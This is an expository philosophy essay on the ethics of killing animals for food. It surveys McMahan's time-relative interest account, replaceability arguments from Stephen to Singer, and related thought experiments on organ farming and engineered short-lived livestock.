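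The philosopher Nils Holtug argues that the account relies on actualism, the view that only interests that exist at some time matter. On that view, an interest that never comes to exist, because the individual dies first, gives nobody a reason to act. He concludes that the account dismisses some satisfactions of interests that seem to matter morally. McMahan denies that he is an actualist and thinks actualism tends to justify whatever one happens to do. In Suffering Now, for example, if the vet saves the animal, it will have an interest in its later happiness, which justifies the treatment. If the vet lets it die, that interest never exists, so letting it die seems right too.

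### Happiness that only offsets suffering

McMahan needs a way to count possible suffering without giving possible happiness the same weight, and he finds one in a common belief about having children, which philosophers call the Asymmetry. Most people think a foreseeably bad life is a reason not to create a child, but they don't think a foreseeably good life is a reason to create one.

It bears on death because McMahan sees little difference between starting to exist and continuing to exist without psychological links. He calls an animal unconnected if it has no self-consciousness and no links with itself beyond the immediate future. His argument runs:

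1. Whether an unconnected animal goes on living is relevantly like whether a new animal with similar prospects comes into existence.
2. If a new animal's life would be bad for it, that is a reason not to create it, but if its life would be good, that is no reason to create it.
3. So if an unconnected animal's future would be bad for it, there is a reason to kill it or let it die, but if its future would be good, that alone is no reason to keep it alive.

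If only suffering counted, we would have a reason to prevent nearly every birth, since almost any animal will suffer at some point. McMahan avoids this conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of weight that happiness can have. It has reason-giving weight if the prospect of it is a reason to bring it about, and offsetting weight if it can make up for suffering. He thinks the happiness of a possible child has only offsetting weight. That happiness can make it permissible to have a child who will sometimes suffer, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to have the child.

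A connected animal has some links with its own future. These give it a present interest in being happy later, so its future happiness has reason-giving weight as well, in proportion to the links. But the reason to prevent its future suffering does not depend on the links at all. Combining the account with the Asymmetry gives these verdicts:

| Case | Unconnected animal | Connected animal |
|---|---|---|
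| Suffering Now | Permissible to save it or to let it die | May be better to let it die |
| Suffering Later | Better to let it die | Better to let it die |

The account now gives the right result in Suffering Later for both kinds of animal. It also gives a reasonably good result in Suffering Now for the unconnected animal. Because that animal has equally weak links to every part of its future, there is no basis for discounting the late happiness more than the early suffering, so the happiness can fully offset the suffering.

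McMahan admits that one case, the connected animal, still looks implausible. This animal has stronger links with itself next week than in five years, so McMahan thinks its distant happiness should do less to make up for suffering that comes soon. On the figures above, 0.625 units cannot offset 3. He calls the result implausible "but not highly implausible".

The account looks worse when we compare two animals. Suppose a dog and a much simpler creature face exactly the same future. It may be acceptable for a vet to save the simpler creature but better to let the dog die, only because the dog has stronger links with its near future. The dog's richer mind would then count against saving it. McMahan could avoid this by letting distant happiness fully offset suffering for animals like the dog too, but he doubts that such happiness can compensate an animal so weakly linked to the time when it arrives.

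McMahan prefers a Weak Asymmetry, on which a good life gives some reason to create an individual, but a bad life gives a stronger reason not to. If the first reason adds to the one from the dog's own links to its future, the two together might favour saving the dog, but he is unsure whether it does.

Some support for treating suffering differently doesn't depend on these cases. McMahan compares giving twenty more years to an existing sixty-year-old with creating someone who will live to eighty instead of someone else who will live to sixty. Helping the existing person seems much more important. But the difference seems much smaller when the choice is between preventing an existing person's severe suffering and creating someone who will not suffer severely instead of someone else who will. Whether anyone already has a stake in the outcome seems to matter more for benefits than for suffering.

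### Bradley on early deaths

McMahan's account is an elaborate way to avoid the claim that the earliest deaths are the worst. Bradley accepts that claim, arguing in *The Worst Time to Die* (2008) that death is typically worse the earlier it comes. McMahan had objected that, if this were so, it would be profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die within seconds.

Bradley replies that it isn't always important to prevent a great harm. Preventing a fetus from existing does not give it the life it would have lost. Likewise, suppose a doctor cures you of a deadly disease, and ten years later you die of an unrelated cause, losing ten more years you would have lived. The cure made the second loss possible, but you have no complaint against the doctor.

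Millum agrees with Bradley about this, and notes that McMahan makes the same point elsewhere. Millum thinks miscarriage provides a better argument. In 2008, the United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths and about 2.5 million other deaths. If early fetal deaths were the worst of all for their victims, preventing them should be one of the most urgent tasks in medicine. Few people think so, including those who believe that we begin to exist at conception. This is good evidence of what people believe, but they could be mistaken, or may not have thought it through.

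Bradley also suggests that an early death could be a huge loss to a fetus and still matter less morally because the fetus has a lower moral status. The same idea could apply to cattle, but low moral status would make a cow's pain matter less as well as her death. On McMahan's account, her weak links to the future reduce only the importance of the years she loses. This fits better with the conventional view that an animal's pain matters a great deal and its death much less.

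### Broome and Campbell on inconsistent choices

The British philosopher John Broome thinks the account leads to inconsistent decisions. Millum describes one of his examples, in which a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless a doctor treats it now. The doctor can treat only one. Today, the adult has the stronger interest in living past that point. But in thirty years the newborn will be in the prime of life and have more to lose than the other patient. On this account, the doctor would have to treat the adult now and wish to reverse the decision later.

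Millum answers that we should measure the badness of a death by the victim's links to the future at the time of death, so the doctor should treat the baby. McMahan's reply about Tommy supports the same conclusion, since both patients will be alive for the next thirty years whatever the doctor does.

In *The Badness of Dying Early*, Broome distinguishes two interpretations of the account and finds a problem with each. On one, the strength of a person's interest in the same event can change during their life. McMahan discusses an example of a woman who has strong links to her 95-year-old self when she is 30, but weak ones when she is 90 because her short-term memory has failed. A painful treatment at 90 would let her live to 95. At 30 she has reason to make sure she will accept it, but at 90 she has reason to refuse.

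McMahan replies that the example is impossible as described, because any memory of her youth that she still has at 95 must have been in her brain at 90. He also denies that such conflicts are always irrational. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and to lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away and makes his wife promise not to let him revoke it. Many readers find these precautions sensible.

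Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, raises a harder problem. Two newborns, Alex and Ben, have a fatal disease, and there are three possible treatments:

| Treatment | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies as a newborn | Lives to 80 |
| Y | Lives to 30 | Lives to 80 |
| Z | Lives to 70 | Dies as a newborn |

Campbell compares them two at a time. Y is better than X because it gives Alex thirty years and takes nothing from Ben. Z is better than Y on McMahan's view, because Alex's death at thirty would take away forty years to which he has strong links, while Ben's loss of eighty years would count for little if he died as a newborn. With Millum's multiplier of a quarter, Alex's loss is 40 and Ben's is 20. But X is better than Z, because it is better to give one newborn eighty years than to give another seventy.

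So Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z. Someone with these preferences might pay to swap X for Y, pay again to swap Y for Z and pay once more to return to X, ending up back where they started but with less money. Campbell concludes that we should give up the claim that the young adult's forty years matter more than the newborn's eighty.

McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* accepts the cycle and argues that it is harmless. Alex's thirty years in Y are a pure gain compared with dying as a newborn, but they mean an early death compared with Z, so their importance depends on the alternative. If all three treatments are available, McMahan would choose Y, because it is good for both children and neither could reasonably complain.

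This means that a doctor who has only Y and Z should choose Z, but should switch to Y if X becomes available, even though the doctor will not use X. According to McMahan, without X, Alex is certain to reach thirty and will then have a strong interest in living on. Once X is available, he might die as a newborn, so he no longer has that advantage over Ben. The explanation is coherent, but it is still strange that whether Ben dies as a newborn can depend on the availability of a treatment nobody should choose.

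The problem is probably less serious for cattle. Campbell's cycle arises only if an individual's links to its future grow so much that losing forty years in adulthood can be worse than losing eighty at birth. A cow's links presumably grow much less. If the discount for a newborn calf is about the same as for an adult cow, the calf's death is usually the greater loss, since the calf has more years ahead, and the cycle does not arise.

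### Pigs, cows and chickens

McMahan suspects that only much simpler animals have no links with their own futures. He thinks most animals that people could rear humanely for food have some, pigs more than cows and cows more than chickens. He treats this as an empirical question, and the studies of memory in pigs and of hens waiting a few seconds for food do not settle the ranking. The table uses invented connectedness factors to show how the ranking could affect the size of the loss, with each lost year worth one unit.

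| Animal | Good years lost | Factor in the first year, and share kept each year after | Loss after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 14 | 0.7 | about 2.3 |
| Cow | 17 | 0.5 | about 1.0 |
| Chicken | 7 | 0.3 | about 0.4 |

The pig suffers the greatest loss, although the cow loses the most years. For all three animals, most of the loss comes from the first year or two. A wholly unconnected animal would have no present interest in its later years, and killing it painlessly would be relevantly like preventing a similar animal from coming into existence. If chickens turned out to be unconnected, their pain would matter as much as before, but the Asymmetry would leave no reason to spare a happy chicken for its own sake. The Weak Asymmetry would leave some reason to spare it.

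These figures matter more for animals than for people. McMahan thinks killing a person with only a day left to live is still seriously wrong, because it fails to respect them as an autonomous person. He does not extend this protection to animals that are not persons, so the reason not to kill a pig depends much more on the pig's interest in living. Human interests can outweigh that interest more easily than they could outweigh a person's claim.

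Harman treats the account as a way of denying that killing an animal does it significant harm. If she is right, someone could condemn cruelty and still hold that painless killing needs no justification. But a discounted loss can still be large. Even if the steer's factor halves every year, killing him is as bad for him as losing one good year counted in full. Anyone who condemns cruelty would demand a justification for causing him pain as bad as that year is good, and it is hard to see why an equal loss should need none. Even if his factor were only a tenth in the first year and fell tenfold every year after that, he would still lose the equivalent of about six good weeks.

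## One animal and twenty meals: weighing a life against the pleasure of eating it

If a steer loses the equivalent of even one good year when a farmer kills him, the farmer needs a justification, and the obvious one is that people enjoy beef. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, asks whether that pleasure is enough to justify benign carnivorism, his term for rearing animals in good conditions, killing them painlessly and eating them.

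### The best case for benign carnivorism

To give the practice its best chance, McMahan describes it under ideal conditions:

- The animals are well fed, safe from predators and free to follow their instincts, and they live at least as well as their wild relatives.
- Without the practice they would never have existed, and far fewer animals would have had good lives.
- Farmers let them live for a considerable part of their natural lifespan.
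- Death takes a comparatively small amount of good from them, and their weak psychological links to the future make that loss matter less.
- A new animal with an equally good life replaces each one that dies.
- People generally enjoy the meat more than they would have enjoyed food made from plants.

Hardly any real farm lets its animals live for much of their natural lifespan. Even beef cattle usually live for no more than about 15 per cent of theirs.

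The main argument for raising animals for meat is that they owe their lives to it. In *The Diner's Defence*, Podgorski quotes an 1896 version by the English critic Leslie Stephen: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." The British philosopher Roger Scruton took a similar view. In *Animal rights and wrongs* (1996), he wrote that people can love animals and still think it right, in some circumstances, to eat them. Mund quotes a later passage in which Scruton added that anyone who values animal life should endorse meat-eating, provided the animals really live rather than endure a "living death".

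R. M. Hare, an English moral philosopher, called himself a demi-vegetarian because he ate a little meat and chose it selectively. In a 1975 article on abortion, he applied the golden rule to people who do not yet exist. He argued that those of us who enjoy our lives are glad to have been born, so we have a reason not to end a pregnancy that would lead to someone else who enjoys life. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, points out that the same reasoning could justify breeding happy animals and then painlessly slaughtering them. But the golden rule seems to support only breeding the animals, because people who are glad that their parents had them would not usually be glad if their parents killed them.

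Nick Zangwill, another British philosopher, goes further and argues that we have a duty to eat meat from animals with good lives. Humans and sheep have benefited each other for thousands of years, and he thinks this history creates obligations, much as a history of friendship does. New Zealand's millions of sheep could not survive in the wild, and farmers would stop breeding them if nobody ate them. He therefore thinks vegans are letting the sheep down. His argument excludes factory-farmed meat, and he estimates that at least about 5 per cent of meat comes from animals whose lives are good enough.

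### Twenty diners and several years of grazing

McMahan first considers the moment of killing. Suppose the animal would provide one meal each for twenty people. They would eat dinner anyway, so they stand to lose only the difference in pleasure between a meal with meat and an equally well-prepared meal without it. That difference is probably slight, and people spend only a few minutes of a meal tasting the meat. The animal would lose several years of life, in which it would eat several times a day and enjoy other things too. He thinks the animal's interest clearly outweighs the diners', even after he discounts it heavily for the animal's weak links to its own future.

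He expects some readers to complain that this is just what an academic would say, and that meals are among the great pleasures of most people's lives. He replies that this complaint strengthens the case against killing the animal. Anyone who has lived with a dog or a horse knows how much animals enjoy eating, and the killed animal would lose thousands of meals.

In a later essay, McMahan supposes that each diner gets ten extra units of pleasure from the meat, or 200 in all. He doesn't say how large a unit is. If it is the pleasure an animal gets from a minute of contented eating or lying in the sun, and the animal has an hour of such pleasure a day, it gets 60 units a day and passes the diners' total on the fourth day. In a year it gets about 22,000. The diners' pleasure would outweigh the loss of five such years only if we counted that loss at less than about a 550th of its full size.

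If the steer's connectedness factor halves every year, the steer loses the equivalent of one good year, which is still 110 times the diners' gain. If an animal's pleasure also counts for only a tenth as much as a person's, because the animal has lower moral status, the loss is still eleven times the gain.

But twenty meals is closer to what a large turkey provides than to what a steer does. McMahan (2019), in *Eating meat*, says that a pig provides about 100 meals. A beef animal provides roughly 1,000, and a chicken perhaps four. The next table combines these figures with the invented connectedness factors used earlier for pigs, cows and chickens.

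| Animal | Meals | Diners' extra pleasure | Animal's loss after the discount | Diners win if we count that loss at less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 100 | 1,000 | about 51,000 | about 2% |
| Cow | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 22,000 | about 45% |
| Chicken | 4 | 40 | about 8,800 | about 0.5% |

McMahan's verdict holds for pigs and chickens under almost any assumption, but it is much less secure for cattle. If the cow's pleasure counts for only a tenth as much as a person's, the diners' pleasure easily outweighs her loss. Without the discount for connectedness, she loses 17 full years, or about 374,000 units, and the diners' pleasure outweighs that only if we count it at less than about 3 per cent. So a defender of beef has to discount the cow's life twice, once for her weak links to her future and again for her status. By the same arithmetic, people should give up chicken long before beef.

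The ten units are also a guess. McMahan suspects that people who say they can't enjoy plant food as much haven't eaten enough of it. He has known hundreds of vegetarians and vegans, and only a few thought, after months or years, that they enjoyed food less. This is weak evidence, because people who missed meat badly have probably gone back to eating it. But if the difference in enjoyment shrinks with practice, habitual meat-eaters overestimate how much pleasure they would lose by giving up meat.

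Adding up the diners' pleasures may also give them too much weight. McMahan asks how much suffering we could inflict on one person to give twenty others ten extra units of pleasure each, and answers that it could be a tiny amount at most. If an animal's suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's, we could inflict ten times that amount on an animal, which is still small. Someone who accepts this but would kill the animal for the same twenty meals must think that a small amount of suffering is worse than the loss of years of good life. We may refuse to hurt the person because people have rights, which would make the comparison with animals less direct. But most people would also refuse to hurt a dog badly to make dinner more enjoyable for a group of people.

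### Owing one's life to the farm

This comparison leaves out the good years the animal has already had, thanks to the people who now want to eat it. Stephen and Scruton would say this is the most important fact about the animal.

McMahan accepts part of this. He denies that benign carnivorism is better for the animals than never existing, because "better" implies that they would otherwise have been worse off, and an animal that never exists isn't badly off. For the same reason, he thinks even a life of constant agony isn't worse for an animal than never existing. But a life can still be good or bad for the animal that lives it, so the practice as a whole, including the early death, can be good for a contented cow.

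This gives nobody a reason to start the practice for the animals' sake. Interests begin only when an individual exists, so creating a cow doesn't satisfy any interest of hers. Once she exists, she has an interest in staying alive, and he thinks that having been given life doesn't count against that interest. If giving someone life entitled people to take it back, parents would be allowed to kill their children.

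Mund notes that a general rule allowing people to offset harms with earlier benefits would also let you rob someone whose life you had saved. Podgorski imagines a culture in which parents raise their first two children lovingly, then have more children because they enjoy beating them. They kill these extra children once they are old enough to fight back. The beatings are infrequent enough that the children's lives are worth living, and without the custom these children would never have been born. Theodore, a third child, may have no complaint about the events that led to his birth, but he certainly has one about each beating, because he would still exist without it.

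Zangwill replies that history matters. He imagines a sheep that suddenly gains the ability to reason and talk for an hour, and protests against its slaughter. He would call it a selfish free rider, because it has benefited from a practice that can keep giving sheep good lives only if each one dies when its turn comes. The example works against him, since he holds that people have special rights because they can reflect on their own minds and change them in response to reasons. If that is why we may not farm people, the sheep seems to have the same protection for that hour.

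A subtler defence is that we should judge the practice as a whole, with the killing as just one part of it. McMahan compares this with an argument about nuclear weapons. Suppose a government could permissibly build a machine that would automatically destroy an enemy country if it attacked, because the machine would make an attack much less likely. It might also be permissible to threaten retaliation for the same reason. But if the enemy attacked anyway, carrying out the threat would kill millions of people for no purpose. He concludes that an act isn't permissible just because it is part of a good policy, and that its permissibility depends on the reasons for and against it at the time.

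Slaughter does at least serve a purpose when it happens, since it provides meat and pays for the next generation of animals. The value of replacing one animal with another is a separate issue. McMahan's example still shows that a farmer can't justify killing a cow just by pointing out that his plan to rear and kill her was good for her.

### Logan's reply

David Logan, whose essay won an honourable mention in an Oxford undergraduate prize, thinks this misses the point. Logan, in *When Eating Meat is OK*, argues roughly as follows:

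1. It is good for an animal to be created with a pleasant life.
2. Killing it painlessly harms it, but the good of its life outweighs that harm.
3. The farmer would not create the animal without also killing it.
4. If the benefit of a practice outweighs its harm, and would not occur without it, the benefit offsets the harmful act and makes it permissible.
5. So killing the animal is permissible.

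Logan thinks the nuclear example fails to test the fourth step, because a government would be willing to make the threat without carrying it out. The farmer, by contrast, could rear the cow and spare her, but would not. He therefore thinks that the farmer's only realistic options are to create the animals and kill them or never to create them, and that McMahan compares killing them with sparing them, which the farmer would never do.

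He repairs the nuclear example by imagining a strongman president who will either make a threat and carry it out if defied, or do nothing. Two countries have a million people each. If the president does nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy will destroy his country, so the expected death toll is 200,000. A threat cuts the chance of war to 1 per cent, but a war would now kill everyone in both countries, so the expected toll is 20,000. It then seems plausible that the president is permitted to make the threat and carry it out.

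Logan worries that rights may confuse the issue, so he adds a gentler case. Ella could adopt Oliver, a thirteen-year-old in a poor orphanage, and give him a much better life. But she cares so much about her career that she will sometimes brush him off when he wants to talk. She could work less but refuses to, and if she had to change her hours, she would choose not to adopt him. Logan thinks it is obviously permissible for her to adopt him.

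She surely may, but it doesn't follow that she may brush him off. If Oliver comes to her upset one evening and she sends him away so that she can finish a report, she lets him down. Telling him that she would never have adopted him if she had thought she would have to listen would not excuse her. The case supports Logan's view about starting a practice, but not his view about each harmful act within it. The same is true of the president. He should not launch the missiles if he can still change his mind after making the threat. If he can't, he has in effect built the automatic machine.

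A simpler problem with the second step is that the harm of death can exceed the benefit of the life. The steer lives three good years and loses seventeen, so on the undiscounted deprivation account the harm is much larger. With the halving discount he loses only one unit, and the step holds. But a pig killed at six months has had half a unit of good life and loses 2.3 units even after the discount, and a chicken killed at nine weeks has had about a sixth of a unit and loses 0.4. Logan avoids this problem by requiring that the animals live for a significant part of their natural lifespan, which rules out nearly all the meat that people now call humane.

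Logan's fourth step also favours people who refuse to keep animals they can't kill. Suppose two farmers keep identical herds. One likes his cows and would have kept them even if he could not kill them, so on Logan's principle their good lives don't excuse the killing. The other would not have kept cows on those terms, so the principle excuses him. Mund imagines people who buy pets and painlessly kill them when a long holiday or a house move makes keeping them slightly inconvenient. If these owners wouldn't have bought a pet on any other terms, Logan's principle seems to excuse them too.

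Logan concedes in a footnote that his principle may not apply when the agent has a duty to provide the benefit without the harm, because what someone is willing to do doesn't matter if they have a duty to do otherwise. This is a large concession, since a farmer may well have a duty to look after an animal once he has bred it. Godfrey-Smith (2022), in *Food and Farming*, observes that farmers have complete responsibility for their animals, since they cause the animals' births and usually their deaths, and largely control their lives in between.

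To work out how much such a duty could require, Mund imagines a parakeet breeder left with many birds she can no longer sell. He doubts that she has to let her children go without medical care for the birds' sake, but thinks she should give up foreign holidays and a second car before she abandons them. If farmers have a similar duty, Logan's principle will not excuse those who could afford to keep their animals or find them a home. Farmers who could not afford this have a better excuse, but it rests on the cost of care and would apply equally to animals they had found by the roadside.

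Logan's argument may work better for customers than for farmers. Podgorski points out that a farmer can spare an animal that already exists, but a shopper can't. Buying a chicken today may lead a farmer to rear another next year, and the shopper can't bring about that chicken's life without its death. Podgorski argues that, if the animals' lives are worth living, this can answer the objection that diners harm future animals, even if the farmer wrongs them. Most people would find this defence hard to accept if the farms bred human beings.

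### People bred for their organs

McMahan imagines a world so full that people may have a child only when someone dies. Many patients are dying because they can't get organ transplants. To save them, everyone agrees to allow some extra births, on the condition that doctors will painlessly kill these extra people at fifty and give their organs to patients under thirty. The extra people have good lives and would not otherwise have existed, and the patients gain more than the extra people lose.

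This is plainly wrong, although the reasons for it are far better than the reasons for eating beef. McMahan explains that persons have a right not to be used in this way, however good the arrangement has been for them. If cows had the same right, killing them for beef would be wrong for the same reason. He doubts that they do, so he relies on weighing interests when he argues against benign carnivorism.

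In his later essay, McMahan changes the example so that this explanation no longer works. Scientists create embryos that will grow into people with severe cognitive impairments and minds no more developed than an animal's. These people live contentedly until doctors painlessly kill them and use their organs to save several others. They are not persons in the philosophical sense, so if only persons have the right, nothing protects them except their interests. The practice still seems unacceptable, and McMahan takes this as evidence against humane farming.

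A defender of farming could say that being human makes the difference, but McMahan has argued at length that species has no moral importance in itself. The other reply is to distrust our reaction to the example, since it may partly reflect a reasonable fear of what doctors with that power would do next, which we are supposed to ignore. Still, people who use the "they owe us their lives" argument rarely say that it would also cover these human beings, and they need to explain why it doesn't.

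### Cows that die on schedule

The nuclear example also suggests a way to avoid McMahan's own objection. A government that builds the automatic machine acts only once and never has to decide whether to retaliate. Perhaps farmers could likewise arrange never to have to decide whether to kill.

McMahan imagines a breed of animal with genes that make it die suddenly, in good health, at the age when its meat tastes best. Farmers would give these animals pleasant lives and then collect the bodies. Nobody would act against the animals' interests. The practice wouldn't even shorten their lives, since they couldn't have lived longer (he assumes there is no antidote). He finds it hard to see what could be wrong with this.

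McMahan hesitates because of the human version, in which scientists create people whose genes will make them die at fifty with healthy organs. This also seems wrong, but the reason isn't obvious. Nobody kills these people, and they don't seem to have a right to the possibility of living past fifty, since a couple could permissibly have a child even if any child of theirs would inherit a fatal condition of that kind. It might be objectionable to use people for their organs, but doctors could take organs only from those who freely agreed. Perhaps it is unfair to create a class of people with shorter lives than everyone else, but that unfairness makes nobody worse off, and McMahan doubts that it is serious enough to explain why the practice seems wrong.

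He finds one difference between the human and animal cases. If a random mutation made some people die at fifty, most of us would want to help parents avoid passing it on. If a similar mutation appeared in a breed of cattle, we might be pleased to have meat without slaughter, and would see no more reason to remove it than to make mice live as long as elephants. He isn't sure this reaction is trustworthy.

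In *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, Tatjana Višak (2023) compares the two ways of ending animals' lives early. She calls ordinary benign carnivorism the "mundane practice" and the other the "engineering practice". In her reading, McMahan feels that engineering would be no real improvement, because it would still harm the animals, but he can't explain why. His essay is a little more favourable to engineering than she suggests, though he treats the human version as a reason for doubt.

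Suppose a farmer shoots an ordinary cow at three, and a cow engineered to live only three years dies at the same age. Each has had three good years. On what Višak calls the total-duration view, which she finds plausible, longer-lived animals can have more lifetime well-being simply because they have time for more good moments. On this view, the two cows have had equally good lives, and both have had much less well-being than a cow that lives well to 20. Someone could instead measure each life against the natural lifespan of the animal's kind. The engineered cow would then have had a complete life and the ordinary cow only a small part of one, although their days were exactly alike. On that view, a breeder could improve cows' lives just by shortening their natural lifespan.

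The deprivation account distinguishes the two deaths because shooting the ordinary cow deprives it of seventeen good years, while the engineered cow had no more to lose. To condemn both practices equally for the animals' sake, we would have to explain how a short natural lifespan can wrong an animal that could not have existed with a longer one. We could instead say that breeders should create longer-lived animals, but hardly anyone thinks that hamster breeders ought to breed tortoises. Višak concludes that defending the common reaction would require both a theory of population ethics that nobody has yet worked out and an account of welfare that works for breeds with different lifespans.

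It is also unclear whether the engineering practice is harmless. If the farmer breeds from a strain that already dies at three, he shortens no animal's life. But if he edits an embryo that would otherwise have grown into an ordinary cow, he has arguably taken seventeen years from that same animal, much as if he had implanted a timer in a newborn calf to stop its heart. If someone then invented a cheap antidote, every animal in the herd would have a long future to lose. In deciding whether to give it to them, the farmer would again be weighing their remaining years against people's meals.

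## A happy animal killed and replaced by another

A farmer with a small flock of contented hens painlessly kills one to eat and hatches another that will be just as contented. Benign carnivores usually defend such a killing by citing the meals it provides or the good years the animal has already had. The replaceability argument is based instead on the good life the next animal will have. Singer finds this argument in Leslie Stephen's remark about pigs and bacon. People who eat a pig are responsible for its death, but their money also brings another pig into existence, and according to the argument, the benefit to the new pig makes up for the loss to the old one.

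### Counting one hen or two

Utilitarians who agree about how happy each hen would be can still disagree about which hens count. On the total view, we should maximize total well-being, either by making existing individuals happier or by creating more happy ones. On the prior existence view, we should consider only individuals who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide.

Suppose the farmer's hen has five good years ahead of her, each worth one unit, and a new hen would also have five.

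| What the farmer does | First hen's future | Second hen's life | Total view | Prior existence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first hen | 5 | never exists | 5 | 5 |
| Kills her and hatches the second | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Keeps her and hatches the second | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

On the total view, replacing the hen is as good as keeping her, since either choice gives five units. On the prior existence view, the second hen's years don't count when the farmer is deciding, because she will exist only if he chooses to hatch her. On this view, killing the first hen is therefore a net loss of five units.

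As the bottom row shows, the total view favours keeping both hens if the farmer has room for them. He can therefore defend the killing only if the second hen could not exist without it. This is often true on a commercial farm, because selling the meat pays for the next flock.

On the total view, how long each hen lives makes no difference if another replaces it. If a farmer kills a hen every year and hatches another, five hens living one year each have the same total welfare as one hen living five equally good years. A defender of farming can therefore answer the objection that a pig killed at six months loses far more than it has had by replying that, on the total view, later pigs live the years that the first pig loses.

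The total view can even require the farmer to replace a hen, if the new one would be slightly happier. Delon points out in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that Hare accepted this and thought we should replace animals whenever doing so has the best results.

Singer compares the total view to treating animals as receptacles for something valuable, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as the contents don't spill. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure can't exist apart from someone who feels it. He also thinks the total view is awkward for meat-eaters. If it is good to create happy lives, it seems best to fill the planet with as many happy beings as it can hold, which might mean replacing nearly all humans with a much larger number of small, happy animals. A meat-eater could answer that happy people are worth more than happy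 mice. But most farmland can support more people if we grow plants on it than if we rear animals, so this answer counts against eating meat.

### Why Singer gave up the prior existence view

Singer at first rejected Stephen's argument. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he agreed with Henry Salt, an early English campaigner for animal rights, who had called it "the logic of the larder". Salt replied that a person who exists may be glad to have lived, but that it makes no sense to say that anything is good or bad for someone who never exists. According to *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics* (Allegri, 2025), Singer changed his mind in *Practical Ethics*, first published in 1979, under the influence of Derek Parfit.

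The prior existence view has trouble with the case of a couple who know that any child they conceive will have a short life full of pain. The child will exist only if they conceive it, so on this view its pain is no reason against conceiving it, though nearly everyone thinks it is. But if we count a possible child's pain, we must either count a possible child's pleasure too, and so reject the Asymmetry, or justify the Asymmetry by explaining why only the pain counts.

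Singer puts more weight on an example of Parfit's about two women. One is pregnant with a fetus that has a defect, which will make the child's life significantly worse but still worth living. She could cure it by taking a harmless pill, but doesn't bother. The other is about to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will have the same defect, and no treatment will help. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child, but she doesn't bother.

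The two women seem to act equally wrongly. The pregnant woman has harmed her child, who could have been healthy. But if the other woman had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she did have has a life worth living and could not have had a better one. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. If she still acted wrongly, it seems we must care about the child she could have had instead, and so take into account individuals whose existence depends on our choices. Singer thinks this brings us a step closer to accepting replaceability.

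McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, argues that the child example doesn't apply to the farmer's choice, because it concerns which child will exist, not how many. Parfit called this a Same Number Choice. The farmer faces a Different Number Choice, because only one hen ever exists if he keeps his hen, and two exist if he replaces her.

McMahan compares two pairs of choices to show that the difference matters. In the first pair, one choice is to have a child who will live to 80 instead of a different child who would live to 60, and the other is to save a sixty-year-old who will then live to 80. Each adds twenty years. Parfit thought the reasons for these two choices were equally strong, and some people may agree. In the second pair, one choice is to save a twenty-year-old who will then live to 80, and the other is to create a new person who will live to 60. Each adds sixty years, but it is very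 hard to believe that creating the new person is as important as saving the existing one, and Parfit never claimed that it was.

McMahan adds that Parfit's judgment conflicts with Singer's later theory, which holds that giving people what they already want matters more than producing the same amount of good by creating someone. So the case of the two women is evidence against the prior existence view, but it doesn't show that a new life can make up for a killing.

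### Sleeping hens and newborn babies

In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer tentatively proposed a compromise, applying the prior existence view to self-conscious beings and the total view to beings that are conscious but not self-conscious, so that only the latter were replaceable. According to Allegri, Singer dropped this compromise in the second edition (1993) and applied the total view to both groups. He then needed another reason why persons are not replaceable, and found it in preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. Killing a person usually frustrates many of their most important preferences, and the birth of someone else does not satisfy those preferences.

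On a pure version of this theory, a hen that has no preferences about the future has nothing to lose, so killing her would not be wrong even if nobody replaced her. Singer did not want to accept this. In the third edition (2011), he said explicitly that pleasure is good whether or not anyone has a preference for it. On that view, killing a happy hen causes a loss of pleasure, which a new hen can make up for.

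Singer supports this with an argument about sleep. He imagines animals whose conscious states are not linked over time. They expect nothing when they fall asleep, and when they wake they don't know that they existed before. If someone killed them in their sleep and replaced them with similar animals, the result would be the same, in terms of their awareness, as if the original animals had woken up.

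On the deprivation account, killing the first hen is bad for her because she would have enjoyed the morning and now won't. It doesn't matter that no hen would notice the exchange, since a sleeping person wouldn't notice being killed either. The argument for replacement is more persuasive when it is based on psychological connectedness. If nothing in the hen's mind links her to tomorrow, her own future is not much more hers than the new hen's would be.

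Real hens may not be like this. In 1979 Singer counted fish, reptiles and perhaps birds as conscious but not self-conscious. By 2011 he thought some birds were persons, and he did not rule out that chickens were too. Allegri quotes a 2006 book in which Singer and Jim Mason wrote that chickens can learn to wait 22 seconds for a larger meal. They seem to have had in mind the experiment with two keys, in which the hens waited six seconds and then had 22 seconds to eat. The evidence is therefore weaker than they thought, though Singer's doubts about which animals are self-conscious don't rest on hens alone.

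Singer has also come to see the line as blurred. In the National Humanities Center's *Comments on* (2011), which collects responses to an extract from the book, he accepted that animals anticipate the future to different degrees. He thinks it is wrong to painlessly kill an animal that looks only a little way ahead, but less wrong than killing one with a clearer and longer view of its future.

If hens without self-consciousness are replaceable, humans at the same mental level should be too. According to McMahan, Singer had recognised this by 1985. In *4.1 Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability*, an extract from *Practical Ethics* posted on a teaching website, Singer (2012) begins his argument about babies with prenatal testing, pointing out that many women abort a fetus with haemophilia or Down's syndrome and then conceive another. Neither condition makes life not worth living,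 so these parents in effect treat the fetus as replaceable. He can't see how birth could make the difference, since a newborn is no more self-conscious than a fetus. He concludes that parents of a severely disabled newborn should be able to choose its death, and that killing it is often not wrong at all.

Singer recognises that this conclusion would not follow if another couple were willing to adopt the baby. Its parents could then have their next child anyway, so killing the baby would be a loss with no gain to offset it, as killing a hen would be if there were room for both her and her replacement.

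Singer gives an example much like McMahan's contented organ donors with animal-like minds. He imagines a modern Leslie Stephen declaring that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the donors. Defenders of farming who reject this defence of organ farming have to explain why it works for hens.

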